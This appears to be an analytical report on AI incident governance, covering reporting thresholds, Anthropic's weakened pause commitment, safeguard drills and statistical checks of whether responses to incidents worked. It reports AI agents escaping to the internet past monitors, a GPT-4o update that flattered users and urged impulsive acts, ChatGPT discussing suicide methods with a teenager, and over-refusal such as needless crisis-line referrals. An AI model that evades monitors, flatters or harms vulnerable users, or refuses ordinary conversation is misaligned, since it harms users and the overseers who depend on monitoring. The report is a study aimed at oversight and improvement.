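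Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report *serious incidents* without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is in this group. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice should report within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

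The year's events support Arnold and Llerena's 2026 finding that such thresholds miss early warnings. California's law probably would not have required anyone to report the agents that reached the internet in May, the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the unwanted visa applications.

In the earlier three-step calculation, monitors missed one escape in 50, and one missed escape in 200 ended in catastrophe. If developers report only disasters, regulators get their first report when the first disaster happens. If developers report every missed escape, regulators can expect about 200 warnings for each disaster at those rates. Reporting every escape, caught or missed, would produce about 10,000 reports per disaster, more than an agency could investigate one by one. A sensible rule would require an individual report of each missed escape, plus regular totals of caught escapes and runs. Developers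 can find missed escapes only by looking back through their records, so the rule would also have to require that search.

### Candour and legal exposure

Companies have good reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. OpenAI published its account of the July breach in August. Alabama subpoenaed the company that month, and California sued it in November. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't waive penalties for honest mistakes the way aviation rules do.

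A similar bargain for AI could bar regulators from punishing a company using its own report of a near miss, if it reported promptly. Regulators could still punish the company using evidence they found elsewhere, and the protection would not cover any incident that harmed outsiders. The public would lose little, because regulators would probably never have heard of most of these near misses otherwise.

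The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot who reports a mistake risks their career, while a large developer may treat a fine as an ordinary expense and use immunity to avoid scrutiny. A company should therefore lose its immunity if it fails to fix a fault it reported or keeps reporting the same one. Engineers should also be able to report directly to an outside body without their employer's permission.

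### Promises that a company can withdraw

Voluntary commitments can take effect without an incident, because a company can promise in advance to stop when its models reach a certain level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause whether or not other developers did.

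Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop development, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic still promised to delay development in some circumstances and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. California's law allows such a change. Large developers must follow the safety plans they publish, but they may revise a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

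Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's argument is strongest on whether pausing alone would make the world safer, which depends on how far ahead the company is and whether others would follow. It is weaker on whether anyone can now rely on the company's restraint. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is the situation competition creates. Still, if Anthropic expected to break the promise, withdrawing it openly was better than letting outsiders count on it.

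On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

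The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is relevant to critics who hoped for a slowdown, but Amodei's stated purpose was to improve protection. Anthropic could publish which weaknesses it fixed in those weeks and how it tested the fixes, to show whether the delay improved protection.

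The delay is also little evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a quiet period. No single incident prompted it, but it followed five months of breaches, disclosures and public criticism, including Anthropic's own reports in October. A better test would be whether the company accepts a similar delay after a year without public scrutiny.

### Practices for quiet years

Organisations should review their safeguards on fixed dates. One that does so only after an incident will examine them when people are most alarmed and then ignore them for years. California's law requires large developers to review their safety plans every year, which is a good start. The reviewer should ask what each safeguard has caught, when someone last tested it and what would happen without it. If nobody gets round to the review, the safeguard should stay in place.

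A safety budget needs a minimum so that small cuts don't add up to a large one. A safety team that loses 10% of its budget in each of seven quiet years ends up with 48% of what it had, although nobody decided to halve it. The minimum should rise with exposure, because a company that runs twice as many agents needs more monitoring even if the number of incidents stays the same. A minimum can also protect spending that no longer does any good, so managers should be free to move money between safeguards, but moving it out of safety should require approval in a dated review.

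Drills show whether a safeguard still works. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but ending the run took two and a half hours. A drill could have revealed that delay without a real agent loose on the internet. An organisation could stage an escape every three months, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long they take to notice it, find someone with authority and stop the run. The results would also give managers fresh evidence in a year with no incidents. People soon learn to pass a drill that never changes, so the scenarios should vary, and some should come from near misses that don't fit a familiar category.

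Anyone who wants to loosen a safeguard should meet the same standard of proof as someone who wants to tighten one. Both should estimate the costs and the harm prevented or allowed, and say how they will check the result. This protects against both neglect and overcorrection. It would have made it harder for Congress to loosen the bank rules in 2018 or for the EPA to drop cheap audits without data. It would also have made the 1,500-hour rule easier to relax, because Congress adopted that rule on less evidence than the FAA later demanded from Republic.

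When neither side has enough evidence, the organisation can loosen the safeguard in some places first. The EPA could drop the safer-technology requirement at a random half of the plants it covers, keep it at the others and compare them after five years. Serious accidents are too rare to settle much on their own, so the EPA should also count near misses and leaks, and inspect both groups equally closely.

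## Checking a year later whether the response worked

Before anyone renews, loosens or copies a safeguard, they should know whether it did any good. Comparing incident counts before and after the response nearly always makes it look more effective than it was, because people respond when the count is unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

### Why most responses look successful

Suppose 100 products each average 4 incidents a quarter. In any one quarter, each has about a 5% chance of 8 or more, so about five products will look alarming. Those five will average nearly 9 incidents that quarter and about 4 the next, even if nobody does anything. If the company sends a safety team to each one, almost every team can truthfully report that incidents fell, on average by more than half. A count that is extreme partly through luck is usually followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians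 call *regression to the mean*.

A longer baseline guards against crediting the response for a drop that would have happened anyway. Suppose one of the five products averaged 4 incidents a quarter over the 12 quarters before its bad one, which had 8. The gamma-Poisson formula then predicts (48 + 8) ÷ (12 + 1), or about 4.3, incidents for the next quarter without any response. The company should compare the result with 4.3, not 8.

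The check should wait a year because one good quarter could be luck. If a product averaged 4 incidents a quarter, halving the rate would bring the average down to 2, but an unchanged product would still have 2 or fewer in a quarter about 24% of the time. Over a year, an unchanged product would average 16 incidents and have 8 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A smaller improvement, from 16 a year to 12, is still hard to tell from luck after a year, because an unchanged product has 12 or fewer 19% of the time.

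Neither a baseline nor a control chart can show whether a change in the rate came from the response or from something else that changed at the same time, such as the number of users. To find out, the company needs a comparison group that also had a bad quarter. If it compares its five alarming products with the other 95, the five will fall from about 8.7 incidents to 4 while the others rise from about 3.7 to 4, because leaving out the unluckiest products made the rest look better than they were. That would make the response seem even more effective. A better method is to collect alarming products over several quarters and treat a random half of them first. If the danger is too serious to leave half untreated for long, the company can still treat the products at different times, as American airports did by accident when they began screening checked bags.

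Growth in usage causes the opposite mistake, making a useful response look like a failure. If usage doubles in a year and a response cuts incidents per use by 25%, the number of incidents still rises by half. Dividing incidents by usage corrects this.

### Seventeen events in self-driving cars

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to measure what happened after responses to AI incidents. They took 75 self-driving vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database and compared the six months before and after each of 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches.

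The measure, *standardised risk*, is the number of incidents in a month minus the monthly average, divided by the standard deviation. The average was about 0.6 incidents a month and the standard deviation about 0.9, so a rise of 1 means roughly one extra incident a month. The measure mostly tracks how many incidents the press reported, because the mileage records needed to turn counts into rates cover only four of the ten and a half years.

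For each event, Abraham and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the two six-month averages differed by more than ordinary variation would usually produce. At the conventional threshold, such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so 17 independent tests would have about a 58% chance of at least one. They therefore corrected for the *false discovery rate*, the share of apparent findings that are false. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies each p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) by the number of tests and divides it by the result's rank, counting from the strongest. If the strongest of the 17 results had a p-value of 0.04, which looks significant alone, the corrected figure would be 0.68.

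None of the 17 events had a significant effect after the correction. The seven that the study lists in detail all have a corrected value of 0.705, so anyone who treated them as real effects should expect about 70% of such findings to be false. Abraham and colleagues had expected nine events to raise the measured risk and eight to lower it, but they were right about the direction of only six of the 17.

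Some individual results show how easily a before-and-after comparison misleads. Risk fell by 1.17 after federal regulators issued guidance in September 2016, but the "before" period included the months after a fatal Tesla crash in May, when risk had gone up, so a return to normal would look as if the guidance had worked. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended testing within days. The study counts the crash and the suspension as separate events but reports the same fall of 0.68 for both, because their before-and-after periods are the same.

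The test doesn't show that the responses failed, because there were too few incidents to reliably detect even a large effect. The database had no self-driving incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in a month, so a typical six-month window held three or four incidents. By a rough calculation, if an event had halved the rate, the test would have detected it about one time in ten, even before the correction. If an event had stopped incidents altogether, the test would have missed it more often than not.

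Better records can show an effect that press reports miss. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the database, risk rose by 0.37 afterwards because the press was paying more attention. But California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, and in those reports Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. This shows only that the cars had stopped driving, so to judge whether a repaired fleet was safer, the state would need its collisions per mile once it was back on the road.

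### Deepfakes and the wrong kind of success

Abraham and colleagues also tested 22 laws, policies and other events against 296 deepfake incidents, using windows of only three months. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the study used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools and the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many incidents to expect. It defined risk as the gap between the actual and expected numbers.

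A few results survived the correction. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and rose by 1.77 after Facebook began a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. International measures such as the EU's AI Act had no detectable effect. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them, but not when they have to reach anonymous users around the world.

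That explanation is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. The database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and about 0.3 a month over the next 20 months, so each three-month window probably held one incident or none. In one of the study's analyses, the fall in risk dates to July 2020, a month before TikTok acted, and is labeled "COVID-era suppression".

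Abraham and colleagues grouped the measures into four waves and found that risk rose significantly after the first two, in early 2020 and early 2022. They attribute this to a trend that was already under way. Legislators tend to act while a problem is growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make a law appear to cause the growth that prompted it.

### OpenAI and users in distress

Most responses to AI incidents can't be checked even this well. Richards and colleagues found that since the database's editors began recording formal company responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. OpenAI has published much more than most companies about how ChatGPT treats people in distress, so its response is a good one to judge in full.

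On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. This and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, so the company released it. It changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

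Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was also too flattering. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A less flattering model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o as the default only in August.

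Meanwhile, more serious harm was happening in long private conversations. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. His family says ChatGPT discussed methods with him more than 200 times. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

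The company added parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a search for conversations about suicide. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 after consulting more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how many users were affected in a given week:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users.
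- 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% rarer since the version of 15 August.

But users had complained that the safer model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. On 14 October Altman said that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He promised a chatbot with more personality, and erotica for verified adults from December. The next day he said that erotica was only one example of the relaxed restrictions, and that OpenAI would still treat people in a mental health crisis differently.

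OpenAI did let users choose a friendlier personality, but it never released the erotica. The company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that would have given about 12 million minors access. After two delays, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026.

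In August 2026 the company instead tightened its rules for teenagers by introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which had stricter limits on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, objected that the company was withholding a less harmful chatbot from adults. The objection has some force. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). But adults have a stronger claim than children to decide what they may talk about, and some of the teen restrictions would be hard to justify for adults.

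*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, tested the teen version of ChatGPT and in October called it an unacceptable risk. Eight states sued OpenAI the following week. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI replied that it had built protections that many rivals lack.

### A scorecard

Five questions cover most of what a reviewer needs to know. The last column gives a judgement on OpenAI as of late 2026.

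| Question | Evidence that would answer it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response address the cause? | A cause that also explains similar failures, and tests showing that it has gone | Partly |
| Did anyone measure side effects? | Harm to the people affected, counted in the same way as the benefit | Very little |
| What other work stopped? | A log of moved staff and dropped plans | Unknown |
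| Did temporary measures end on their conditions? | Conditions written in advance, and a dated decision that cites them | Mostly not |
| Would the responder have noticed if the remedy had failed? | Drills, outside tests, and measures that can come out badly | No in 2025, doubtful now |

OpenAI found the cause of the April update's flattery and promised to add a test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model. Safeguards that weakened over long conversations were a second cause of the trouble, and the evidence on whether they have improved is mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was over 95% reliable on a difficult set of long conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared the models with Common Sense Media in October 2025, praised GPT-5's advice but said it could not pick up harmful patterns that develop over many exchanges. Commercial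 pressure was a third cause. The April update had won its trial partly because users came back to it more often, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The memo he linked to set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

That memo shows that OpenAI tracked one side effect, lost use, which mainly hurts OpenAI. Lost use reveals little about what happened to the users, some of whom may have switched to less careful chatbots. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, so using it less could help people, although unhappy people may simply use it more. The October figures also leave out over-refusal, such as sending people to a crisis line when they only wanted to talk.

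Nothing public shows what other work stopped. OpenAI's investigators began searching for signs of distress in addition to fraud and child exploitation, but outsiders can't tell whether the company hired more people or gave its existing staff more work.

OpenAI had published no conditions for lifting the temporary restrictions that Altman promised to relax. He made the promise 11 days after the update that was supposed to justify it and 13 days before the company published its evidence. OpenAI did set a condition for allowing erotica, which was that it would check users' ages first, and it held the feature back when the checks proved unreliable. But investors had also objected that the feature risked the company's reputation for little gain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The condition might not have held if the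 feature had promised more money.

The most important question is whether OpenAI would have noticed a failure, because that determines how much its other evidence is worth. In April 2025 it would not have. It learned about the flattery within two days because users mocked it online, but it had no way to see the people in distress. Such gaps are common. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The true share is probably higher, since problems that a company catches and fixes privately seldom reach the news.

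OpenAI now checks ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress, but outsiders are still finding failures. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on the alerts meant to warn families. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes trouble locating a feature that connects people at risk with someone they trust. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Staff could pose as teenagers in crisis in a monthly drill to measure how often an alert reaches the parent.

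### Where the evidence runs out

OpenAI's figures measure the model's answers, and they are less certain than they look even as a measure of those. The company used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it. Clinicians who judged for themselves found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

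The most dramatic result is also the most doubtful. On an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%. But the company built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. If those failures were partly luck, a new model that was no better would still score higher on the test, because of regression to the mean. The estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, so the fall of 65% to 80% is better evidence.

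Because the condition is so rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the counts of distressed users. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some clinicians fear that the company is understating the danger, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The figures are compatible because OpenAI's counts people who show signs in a particular week, while the studies' counts people who might ever be vulnerable.

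OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, and a year later this had happened. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a new test, developed with more than 80 clinicians, that is broader than the old tests and covers everyday conversations about mental health as well as emergencies. But its scores can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT has improved since October 2025. The company could run the old tests, unchanged, alongside the new one.

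Nobody has shown what happened to the users, and the number of lawsuits is a poor guide. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits in November 2025 and at least eight over deaths by March 2026. By October there were dozens of private suits against it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The number could rise for years even if ChatGPT had become much safer, because suits often come long after the events and publicity encourages more families to sue.

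OpenAI already tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small, separate group of users to see which version people prefer. The next time it changes how ChatGPT responds to distress, it could get better evidence by releasing the change to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart and inviting users in each group to take a confidential survey about how they are and whether they have sought help. Deaths would be too rare to compare, and people in the worst state might not reply. Still, before deciding to relax any restrictions, the company would learn whether the change had helped the people it was for.
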